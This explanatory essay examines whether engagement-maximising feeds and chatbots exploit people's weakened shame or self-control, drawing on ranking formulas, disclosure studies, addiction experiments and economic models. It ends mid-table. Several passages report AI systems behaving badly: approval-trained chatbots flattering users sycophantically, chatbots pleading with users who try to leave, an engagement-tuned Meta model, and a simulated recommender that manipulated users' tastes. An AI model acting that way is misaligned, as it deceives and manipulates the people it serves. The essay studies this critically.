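# Do AI-driven content systems exploit people's lack of shame or restraint? The evidence on engagement maximisation

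## What does it mean to maximise engagement, and to exploit a lack of shame or restraint?

Engagement maximisation means choosing a system's outputs, or training the system, to increase measured user activity such as clicks, replies, viewing time, messages sent or return visits. Two kinds of AI-driven product raise the issue. Social media services such as TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) use machine learning to rank other people's posts. Chatbots write their own replies. They include ChatGPT and companion apps, which are sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to.

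The commercial motive is clearest in feeds. Companies tune them for session length, engagement and return visits because, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, those figures represent the attention they can sell to advertisers. A companion app that relies on subscriptions has a similar interest in retention, the share of users still using a product a given number of days after they started. Critics object that this tuning rewards whatever people consume when shame or self-control is weak, such as a street-fight video at one in the morning or praise so excessive that the user would be embarrassed if a friend overheard it. This objection combines several claims, and separating them requires knowing what the systems do.

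### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X, the software first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows, and others are posts by strangers that a retrieval model has matched to the person's past behaviour. Filters discard duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A larger model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular person will like it, reply, repost it, click, watch the video, linger on it, follow the author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. X (2026) gives the next step in a single line of the documentation that accompanies its code:

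Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the products, and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. Actions that signal displeasure have negative weights.

A small example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much depends on the weights. Post A is a friend's account of a long walk, with a short video. Post B is a clip of two strangers screaming at each other in a car park.

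| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Watch to the end | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Press "not interested" | −20 | 0.005 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | | 1.23 |

The car park post ranks well above the walk, although this reader is far less likely to "like" it and four times as likely to dismiss it. If an engineer cuts the weight on watching from 2 to 0.2 and changes nothing else, post A scores 0.32 and post B scores 0.15. The walk now ranks first, even though the reader's habits are the same.

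*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. X's engineers added a note to the code to explain this because some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a post has a 4% chance of a like from some viewer and a 0.004% chance of a report, the like adds 0.02 to its score and the report subtracts about 0.009.

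X ranks posts mainly by this sum, then makes adjustments. Antipov describes a discount on repeated posts by one author, a multiplier of 0.75 on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and a final reshuffle that keeps similar posts apart.

X kept its additive ranking formula in 2026 but cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study that reconstructs the 2023 version of the ranking. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the formula was a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. He also pointed out that outsiders can learn little from the code alone. The models learn from records of what users did, which the company cannot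 publish without violating their privacy, so even an outsider who knows every weight needs experiments to find out which posts end up on people's screens.

### Tests, proxies and preferences

Companies regularly run their own experiments, usually A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a new version of the product and leave others with the current one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance is due to the change.

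The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case from TikTok, where engineers added a new way of finding candidate videos within a particular category of content. In the live test, their first version raised engagement with that category by about 2.4% but made no significant difference to overall engagement. An improved version added a further 1.8% in the category and 0.011% overall, and the test was sensitive enough to detect even that small overall rise. A company that keeps whatever wins such tests will, over many rounds, accumulate changes that raise engagement, without needing to know why they work. The test result would look the same whether a change helped people find what they were looking for or made the app harder to put down.

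Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about, which here is presumably value to the user. The usual defence of this proxy appeals to revealed preference, meaning what a person is taken to want because of what they did. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) likewise describe engagement-based ranking as treating engagement with an item as a sign of wanting to see it. They contrast this with stated preference, what a person says they want when asked, for instance in a survey about individual posts. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed than with a plain chronological one. This is a revealed preference for the ranked feed, but time spent on the site cannot show whether the same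 people would choose that feed on reflection.

The defence has some merit. People's actions often show what they enjoy better than their descriptions do, and almost nobody fills in surveys about posts. But a person can watch something to the end and wish they hadn't. Formal models make this worry precise by describing how a metric can diverge from what it is meant to measure.

### How a chatbot differs

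A feed shows a selection of what people have posted, while a chatbot writes each reply from scratch for one reader, in the middle of a conversation. Its developer therefore needs a way to make certain kinds of reply more likely.

The basic method goes like this. A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Such a model can produce a curt answer, a kind one or a false one with equal fluency. Next, people look at pairs of replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. From many thousands of these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict how well people will receive a reply. It gives each reply a number, and a common rule ties the numbers to the choices:

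P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If they are equal, people should be equally likely to prefer either reply, and if one is a point higher, people should prefer that reply about 73% of the time. Finally, the developer has the chatbot produce many replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more probable. In a cheaper variant, the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, has it generate several drafts, and sends the user the one with the highest score. Developers can also use ratings from ordinary users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button under a reply.

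A reward model trained on the judgements of paid raters who follow written guidelines predicts those raters' approval, so optimising for its scores does not in itself maximise engagement. A company could use the same method with a different target, such as whether the user sent another message or came back the next day, and it would then be maximising engagement in the strict sense. A reply can earn approval without increasing engagement, and vice versa. A concise, correct answer may be rated highly and end the conversation, while a reply that closes with a teasing question may keep a user typing even if they would rate the whole exchange as a waste of time.

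Training a model on user approval carries its own risk, called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. For example, if a user pastes in a weak business plan, one reply might praise it while another points out that the rent exceeds the projected income. If people press thumbs-up on the praise even slightly more often, the reward model will learn to score praise higher, and training will then produce more of it for everybody, including users who wanted honest criticism.

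### Shame, self-control and "shameless" machines

In ordinary speech, "restraint" covers both shame and self-control, but they need to be separated here. Shame here means restraint that comes from being seen by others, or from imagining it, while self-control means restraint that comes from one's own plans. Someone who won't ask a doctor about a rash but will ask a chatbot has lost the restraint of shame, quite possibly to their benefit. Someone who meant to sleep at eleven and is still scrolling at one has a self-control problem, because they are doing more of something than they planned or would choose on reflection. Being seen by others may not help with this, since a group of friends can stay up too late together without feeling ashamed.

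A feed's records do not label either lapse. What matters is which actions the company counts. Tech Policy Press' *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* distinguishes feeds that optimise for active engagement, such as commenting and sharing, from feeds that optimise for passive consumption, such as watching and browsing. A comment has an audience, so shame still has some purchase on it. Watching usually has none. Narayanan made a related point in his essay on Twitter's code, and approved of the apparent absence of any prediction that a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. Optimising for such implicit actions, he argued, amplifies trashy content that people "can't help rubbernecking" though they would never repost it. (Accounts of the 2023 system differ a little here, since Milli and colleagues count lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among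 the ten behaviours it predicted.)

By May 2026, X's own documentation listed lingering on a post, or "dwell", among the predicted actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code and so a weaker source, puts the weight at 0.004 for each second a viewer is expected to spend on a post. If that is right, the system rewards looking only modestly, since 125 expected seconds count for as much as a like predicted with certainty.

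Active signals can reflect a lapse in self-control just as passive ones can. A furious reply at midnight is public and takes effort, but people can regret it just as easily as an hour of staring at a screen. Milli and colleagues cite an argument by Agan and colleagues that algorithms which learn from passive or impulsive behaviour will tend to reproduce the biases of fast, intuitive thinking. If that is right, what matters for self-control is how deliberate an action was, which can't be reliably judged from how visible it was or how much effort it took.

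Shame also interferes with the obvious remedy of asking people what they want, because a researcher will see their answers. Someone who likes celebrity gossip, and would still like it on reflection, may say they would prefer more science news. So a gap between revealed and stated preferences has at least two possible explanations. The person may have acted against their considered wishes, or they may have given an answer that sounds a bit more respectable than what they really want.

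When people call a chatbot "shameless", they are using the word differently, to describe its text. A reply that calls a dull poem a masterpiece, or that pleads with a user who has said goodnight, is shameless in that a person who wrote it might well be embarrassed. The word doesn't imply that the system has or suppresses any feeling. Embarrassment sometimes stops a human flatterer, but a chatbot will flatter as grossly as its training makes likely, unless the developer has trained against it.

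### Three claims inside one question

To say that AI-driven systems exploit people's lack of shame or restraint is to say at least three things.

1. People are less restrained with these systems than they are elsewhere, or than they would wish to be.
2. Optimisation finds this lack of restraint and rewards outputs that draw on it.
3. People end up worse off as a result.

The claim about restraint is about users. Evidence on it includes comparisons between what people tell a machine and what they tell a person, or between how long they spend on an app and how long they intended to. The claim could be true even of a system that nobody has tuned for anything, and it could be true without anyone being harmed, as in the example of the rash.

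To show that optimisation rewards the lapse, researchers have to compare a tuned system with an untuned or differently tuned one. Suppose that a ranked feed shows angrier posts than a chronological feed drawn from the same followed accounts. Milli and colleagues point out that this would be far from proving the claim, because people might prefer the angrier posts but have no button for saying so. The ranking would then be giving them what they would have picked. To rule this out, researchers also have to ask users about the individual posts, which has the drawback of surveys already mentioned. For chatbots, the matching test would compare what models trained on different signals had learned to write.

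Showing harm requires measuring outcomes over time, such as mood, sleep, loneliness or the quality of people's decisions, preferably in studies that randomly assign what people use. Time spent is not a good measure of harm, since someone might spend an extra hour a day miserable or enjoying a hobby. Harm can also occur without engagement maximisation or exploitation. For example, a chronological feed full of bad news could make its readers miserable without any optimisation.

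Even if all three claims were true, they would not by themselves show that these systems exploit people. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, and profiting from weak self-control, as bakeries also do, is not necessarily unfair.

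## Do people show less shame and restraint with machines than they would wish?

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, people told computers things they kept from other people. Weisband and Kiesler's 1996 meta-analysis of early studies found that people disclosed more on computerised forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. But a computerised form differs from an interview in several ways that could affect disclosure: nobody else is in the room, nobody reads the answers as they come in, and nobody is being friendly.

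### An interviewer with nobody watching

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) isolated one of these differences. Participants sat alone and talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about their sleep and symptoms, nodded and offered sympathy. The experimenters told some participants that a computer ran the character and others that a colleague in another room was watching and controlling it. Independently of what they told participants, they had a human control the character in some sessions and software control it in the rest.

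People who thought they were alone with a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a person was operating the character (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6). They also scored lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer actually operated the character made no difference to either score, so the effect came from believing there was an audience. One participant complained about the observers next door: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

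The result is less certain than it first looks. The researchers analysed only 154 of 239 recruits. They dropped sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed, and everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who controlled the character. Excluding people for what they came to believe can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The paper also gives the effect on fear of judgement as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own means and standard errors imply about 0.4. The questionnaires recorded how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. A journal article by the same team, covered in 2014 by the university's news site, USC Today, went further and reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was listening.

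*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested the virtual interviewer with soldiers, who have a strong reason to hide post-traumatic stress because the army's official health form goes on their record. Twenty-four National Guard members just back from Afghanistan answered three questions about symptoms in three ways. On average they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous copy and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. The interviewer's questions were worded differently, so a second study, of 126 serving soldiers and veterans, used identical wording. They reported 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a smaller gap that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.08).

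In that second study, the effect was clear only among people who had scored low on a separate checklist of symptoms. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer picks up people whom ordinary screening misses. Some of the difference may arise only because a group selected for low scores has little room to go lower. The gap may not be real, but Lucas and colleagues credit the extra admissions to rapport with the character, because the anonymous form already protected the soldiers from consequences.

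### When people hold back from machines

Other experiments point the other way. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same exchange, which ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. Some imagined a doctor in the room, some a doctor typing messages and some a chatbot. People were most willing to answer the doctor in the room (4.78), less willing to answer the typing doctor (4.23) and least willing to answer the chatbot (3.85). They also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

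The gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor could have been due to chance, so only the face-to-face doctor did clearly better than the chatbot. The comparison with the typing doctor is also hard to interpret, because many participants apparently didn't believe they were chatting with a doctor. When asked whether they had been chatting with a machine, they agreed almost as strongly (5.12 out of 7) as those with the chatbot (5.92). Participants in the study also only imagined disclosing something, so they risked nothing by it.

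In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, participants had real conversations with two chatbots, believing that one was a person. They disclosed more to the supposed person, whom they also found more comforting. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, presenting a chatbot as human encourages people to open up even when they suspect it is a bot. Kleinert et al. (2026) report in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that, across two experiments with 492 people, participants still formed a relationship with a partner labelled as AI, but a weaker one, probably because they put in less effort.

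These findings can be reconciled because the supposed human had a different role in each experiment. Gratch and colleagues gave everyone the same artificial interviewer and varied whether people believed there was a hidden observer. In the chatbot experiment, the supposed human listened and replied. People have a reason to hold back when someone is observing them, but also a reason to talk if the listener might understand them. A machine removes both reasons, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how embarrassing the subject is and how much the person wants to be understood.

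### Ordering without a clerk

Shops offer a way to test this without questionnaires. *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions* (Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues, 2014) studied two businesses that removed some of the contact between customers and staff.

Customers at Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, used to ask a clerk for each bottle. In the early 1990s it matched 14 isolated towns into seven pairs and switched one randomly chosen shop in each pair to self-service. Prices and product range stayed the same. In the converted shops, the market share of drinks with hard-to-pronounce names rose by 8.4%. Drinks with hard names that were already popular gained no market share, presumably because customers had learned to say them.

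The second was a pizza chain's delivery restaurant, which started taking orders online in 2009. Goldfarb and colleagues used records of 160,168 orders to compare what the same households ordered by phone and on the website. The average item ordered online had 3% more calories (about 52 on top of roughly 1,700) and 14% more special instructions. Double and triple helpings of bacon increased more than ten times as much as double and triple helpings of vegetables. Convenience explains this poorly, because saying "double bacon" on the phone is no harder than clicking it twice. When these customers next phoned, they went back to plainer orders. The difference disappeared in orders of six or more items, as one would expect if friends or family were already listening.

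Goldfarb and colleagues think embarrassment is the most likely explanation, but they say they can't prove it. Customers in the Swedish shops may instead have feared being misunderstood, and tired people may both avoid the phone and want more bacon. The sales records also don't show which order the customer would stand by. The bacon might be a lapse that a clerk's presence used to prevent, or what the customer had always wanted. The website had no recommendations or ranking, so optimisation can't explain why people showed less restraint there.

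### Relief, and telling too much

Feeling less shame can help people. Goldfarb and colleagues cite work by Ahmad and colleagues showing that patients at a doctor's office were more willing to report domestic abuse on an electronic questionnaire than to an interviewer. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that 5 of 15 people interviewed by a bot felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or evaluated. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* reports a survey about sexual-health chatbots in which most respondents were "somewhat comfortable" disclosing information to one. They were more comfortable giving sensitive health details than identifying details, which suggests that they worried more about where the information would go than about being judged by the bot.

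Talking to a machine may also help in itself. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article about a companion app, cites a study of 98 people by Ho and colleagues in which those who confided in a chatbot benefited emotionally as much as those who confided in a person. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. Their mood was better after each talk, and over the five weeks they disclosed more and reported feeling less lonely, although loneliness can also ease for other reasons.

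Few studies have tested whether people tell machines more than they would wish. *Disclose with Care* (2026) comes closest. A chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, after which some could revise the transcript freely, some could revise it with an AI tool's help, and the rest could not edit it. People with the tool ended up disclosing less identifying information, and their answers remained useful to the researchers. This looks like regret about oversharing, but they may also have been deferring to a tool that pointed out particular sentences.

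*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories donated by users. Of the conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People who used chatbots for companionship tended to report lower well-being. This link was stronger among those who disclosed more, but only in one of the two analyses that tested for it, and unhappy people have more distress to disclose in the first place.

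### Romance and sex as products

Companies have built products on this kind of privacy. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* cites a 700% increase in the number of companion chatbots between 2022 and 2025. That figure counts products, not users, and many of the chatbots may have hardly any users.

The larger AI companies have both loosened and tightened limits on their chatbots. In July 2025 xAI added Ani, a flirtatious anime character, to its chatbot Grok. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then postponed the feature, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them.

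Figures for sexual use are scarce. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of messages and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. Those are small shares of a very large total, and they come from a general assistant that restricted sexual content, so they are weak evidence of demand on apps that sell it. Companion apps may also attract people who would never raise such things with an assistant they use for work.

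### Measuring self-control

To measure lapses in self-control, researchers need to know what a person had planned, preferably from an action that required more commitment than answering a survey.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned two treatments. People in one group could earn about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. People in another group got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own future use.

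The payments cut use of the apps by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. After they stopped, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly habit, since it should have bounced back as soon as the payments stopped if people used the apps only for the pleasure of the moment.

Letting people limit their own use tests for self-control problems, because a person who always does what they planned gains nothing by restricting themselves in advance. People with the limit-setting tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, although nobody paid them to. Participants also tended to underestimate their future use of the apps, so they were only partly aware of the problem.

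The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from a model that combines these results. In the model, temptation is an extra pull that people feel in the moment but do not endorse beforehand. The economists use people's responses to the payments to express this pull in dollars per hour, then calculate how much people would use the apps if the pull were zero and their habits had time to adjust.

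A rough calculation shows why the answer is so much larger than 16%. For every minute that the payments removed, about 0.34 of a minute stayed away in the next period (19/56) and 0.21 in the one after (12/56). If the effect keeps fading at that rate, the original minute and everything that follows add up to about 1.9 minutes. Removing temptation for good would then reduce use in the long run by about

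1.9 × 16% ≈ 30%

The paper's model uses more information than this, including people's forecasts, so the close match is partly luck.

The 31% estimate assumes that people's plans reflect their real preferences and that lapses are mistakes, but someone may set a strict limit on Sunday and have good reasons to ignore it on Wednesday. Participants also knew that researchers were recording their phone use, so some may have set limits to look disciplined. They had volunteered for a study of screen time, so they may not be typical users. The total also includes web browsing, which often has nothing to do with social media. The experiment did not change how any feed ranked its posts, so it can estimate how much use people would rather avoid, but not how much of that use the ranking causes.

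*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) provides an older example, from customers of an online DVD rental service who had no researcher watching them. They chose films ahead of time and returned them whenever they liked. The same customers kept action films and the like for less time than documentaries and other films they felt they should watch. If they rented a worthy film before a fun one, they were 1.3 percentage points more likely to return the two in the opposite order, from a baseline of 12%. The gap narrowed as customers gained experience with the service. People can evidently learn about their own habits, at least when each choice takes days and they can see the unwatched disc at home.

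*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that heavier users of short video did worse on measures of inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself from doing something (a correlation of −0.41). This is a fairly strong association for psychology, but it doesn't show whether watching weakens control or people with weak control watch more.

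### Is it addiction?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use "addiction" in the economist's sense of a habit combined with a self-control problem. Clinicians usually look for more, such as withdrawal, failed attempts to stop and serious interference with the rest of life. Many people meet the economist's definition but are far from meeting the clinical one. The difference matters now that courts are hearing claims about addictive design.

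In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) found that among adult Instagram users in the United States, about 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They argue that most heavy use is a habit triggered automatically by familiar cues, such as a spare moment with a phone within reach.

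Self-control problems can be large even when clinical symptoms are rare. Someone who scrolls forty minutes longer than they meant to every night may sleep badly without having withdrawal symptoms or losing a job. The 18% may also have used the word "addicted" loosely, in which case they were not overestimating anything.

Anderson and Wood also found that prompting users to think of their own Instagram use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it and blame themselves more for using it too much. These are self-reported feelings, so they don't show whether the addiction label changes how much people scroll.

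## Why might a system built for engagement find people's weak points?

A company can reward lapses in self-control without meaning to or knowing it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a mathematical model of a company that wants only to make its users happy. The company can see how long people stay, but not how much good the time does them. They compare the company to a party host who finds an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

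### Two selves in one user

The model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and whose judgement counts as what the person really wants. Four quantities describe what happens as the user goes through a series of posts or videos:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
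- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in the time an item takes.
- *q*, the "span" of the content, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is getting something out of it. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts together gives:

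Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The overrun makes the session longer and lowers its value. Sessions may get longer because of a higher q, which is good for the user, or a higher p, which is bad, and the company can't tell which from session length alone.

The reflective self does have one defence. It decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the average net value would be negative. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the company tries out more and more moreish content while everything else stays the same:

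| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

Each increase in moreishness up to 0.8 lengthens sessions, so it looks like progress to a company that tracks session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. Anything more moreish makes the user quit "cold turkey". They suggest this is why people who publicly announce that they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users.

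When more moreish content is also more valuable, as a gripping documentary might be, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge. In general, if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value, as with a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short clip. When nothing is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

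### A simpler example

An example with invented numbers, simpler than anything in the paper, shows the same effect. Suppose a session starts on impulse, perhaps because the phone buzzed, and continues after each item with probability p. Each item takes one unit of time, which the person could have spent on something worth 1.

Junk has a p of 0.9 and a value of 0.6 per item. Its sessions average 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items, for a net value of 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4. Good content has a p of 0.5 and a value of 1.4 per item. Its sessions average 2 items, for a net value of 2 × (1.4 − 1) = +0.8. A company that ranks by items viewed will choose the junk, because people view 10 items of it per session and only 2 of the good content.

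Here people end up worse off than if they had never opened the app, because their sessions start on impulse. In the full model, the reflective self would stay away, so this can't happen on average. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a real case in which people come across a platform's content embedded somewhere else and start watching without having decided to visit.

### Over-optimising a proxy

The two-selves model concerns one weakness, but a similar problem can arise with any proxy. Suppose engagement with a post depends on its value to the reader plus some other pull, such as outrage or a misleading headline. Among a handful of ordinary posts, the more engaging ones may well be better. But if posts differ much more in pull than in value, the top few out of millions will mostly be posts with exceptional pull. As a company selects more strongly for engagement, the top posts become less like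 the ordinary ones that made engagement seem a sensible measure.

There is some evidence of this at the extremes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, mostly from large platforms. It cites an internal Facebook analysis in which users rated the posts with the highest reach, especially the top 1–2%, as "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. This evidence is indirect because the ratings concern the world, not the reader's own welfare. The paper also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

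Content creators adapt as well. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement by improving their work or by using tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort but annoy users. Users skip anything that isn't worth their time overall. In this model, better content tends to contain more tricks, and a Twitter dataset showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that people tolerate more clickbait when the content is good, so creators improve their work to get away with more tricks. Users can then be worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable posts at random. Even engagement can be lower than if the platform ranked by quality, because ranking by quality would change where creators put their effort.

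Training a chatbot is in effect a search through replies that nobody has written yet, so it has more opportunities than a feed to find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. This seems to have happened with a failed version of a chatbot model that Meta was tuning for engagement.

### Changing what people like

A system can also raise engagement by changing people's tastes so that they are easier to satisfy. Someone with strong, predictable tastes is easier to serve than someone with broad ones, and a standard engagement metric does not depend on whether the person had those tastes before using the system.

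Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected to be shown. Users with some tastes chose more predictably, which allowed more engagement. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise total engagement over a series of choices.

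The far-sighted recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one (7.49 to 5.71), but scored lower when the researchers judged the same recommendations by users' starting tastes (−0.08 to 1.99). It had pushed most users towards one region of taste and then recommended content that suited it. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. When the researchers penalised the far-sighted one for moving people away from their starting tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by starting tastes rose to 6.21.

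This shows that the incentive exists, but not that real systems manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewarded manipulation, and they pointed out that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders do this to real people. It is also hard to say which changes in people's preferences are bad. A teenager who grows to love jazz because of a music app may be grateful for it, even though their tastes have changed a lot.

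### Competition between firms

Competition between platforms may protect users, since people can leave an app that treats them badly. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, find that this depends on whether people have attention to spare. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but people who join gain more from each extra minute, so they spend more time on it.

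Competition can push platforms to be either less or more addictive. A user with several platforms to choose from loses little by refusing to join one of them, so each must be less addictive to attract her. But once she has joined several, each can gain by taking minutes from the others. If she has plenty of free time, the pressure to attract her is stronger and competition helps. If her attention is already used up, addictiveness only changes which platform gets it, so competition makes the services worse. When addictive features are expensive to build, the platforms may all be better off if they could agree to stop building them. Researchers have also simulated language models competing for an audience, where a similar pressure could apply.

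In Ichihashi and Kim's model, limits on usage can reduce addictiveness. Platforms that charge a flat price choose zero addictiveness because they earn nothing from extra minutes, although users are not always better off once they have paid. The flat-price result may not carry over to a companion app with a monthly subscription. People in the model decide only once whether to join, while a subscriber decides every month whether to renew, and a habit makes renewal more likely.

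Competition also makes it hard for a well-meaning company to offer only what is good for people. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model users who choose between a service's recommendations and the alternatives based on how beneficial and how tempting each option is. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched after four months. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

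In this model, the best recommendations for someone who would otherwise be doomscrolling are tempting enough to compete with doomscrolling, while a student who should be revising is best off with dull recommendations or none. A company that sells attention has a commercial reason to help the first person but not the second.

### Why a company might hold back

These arguments leave out a company's interest in keeping its users. People who feel used stop coming back, and an app earns nothing from someone who has deleted it. A company that looks far enough ahead should therefore avoid content that lengthens sessions today but drives users away later. It can do this out of self-interest, without knowing what users are thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves suggest watching the number of active users. If a change makes sessions longer but reduces that number, the content is probably junk.

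Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

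The workshop's participants generally believed that many kinds of quality measure raise long-run retention. They also reported that ranking by predicted engagement retains people better than chronological order does, so engagement ranking doesn't drive users away on balance. Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents and company insiders, who may remember the successes better than the failures. Still, the two experiments are the best evidence that self-interest can restrain a platform.

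Maximising long-run engagement can even mean sending users away for a while. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people whose interest declines the longer they consume, so a well-timed break may keep them engaged for longer overall. Because the break is treated as a way to raise engagement, it would appeal even to a company that doesn't care about its users' wellbeing.

### When retention is a weak check

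Whether the argument works depends on what the company maximises. Suppose people in the example have one session a day, and that 10% of those who get junk content quit after each session, compared with 5% of those who get good content.

| | Junk | Good content |
|---|---|---|
| Items per session | 10 | 2 |
| Average number of sessions before quitting | 10 | 20 |
| Total items viewed per user | 100 | 40 |
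| Share of users left after 30 sessions | 4% | 21% |
| Total net value per user | −40 | +16 |

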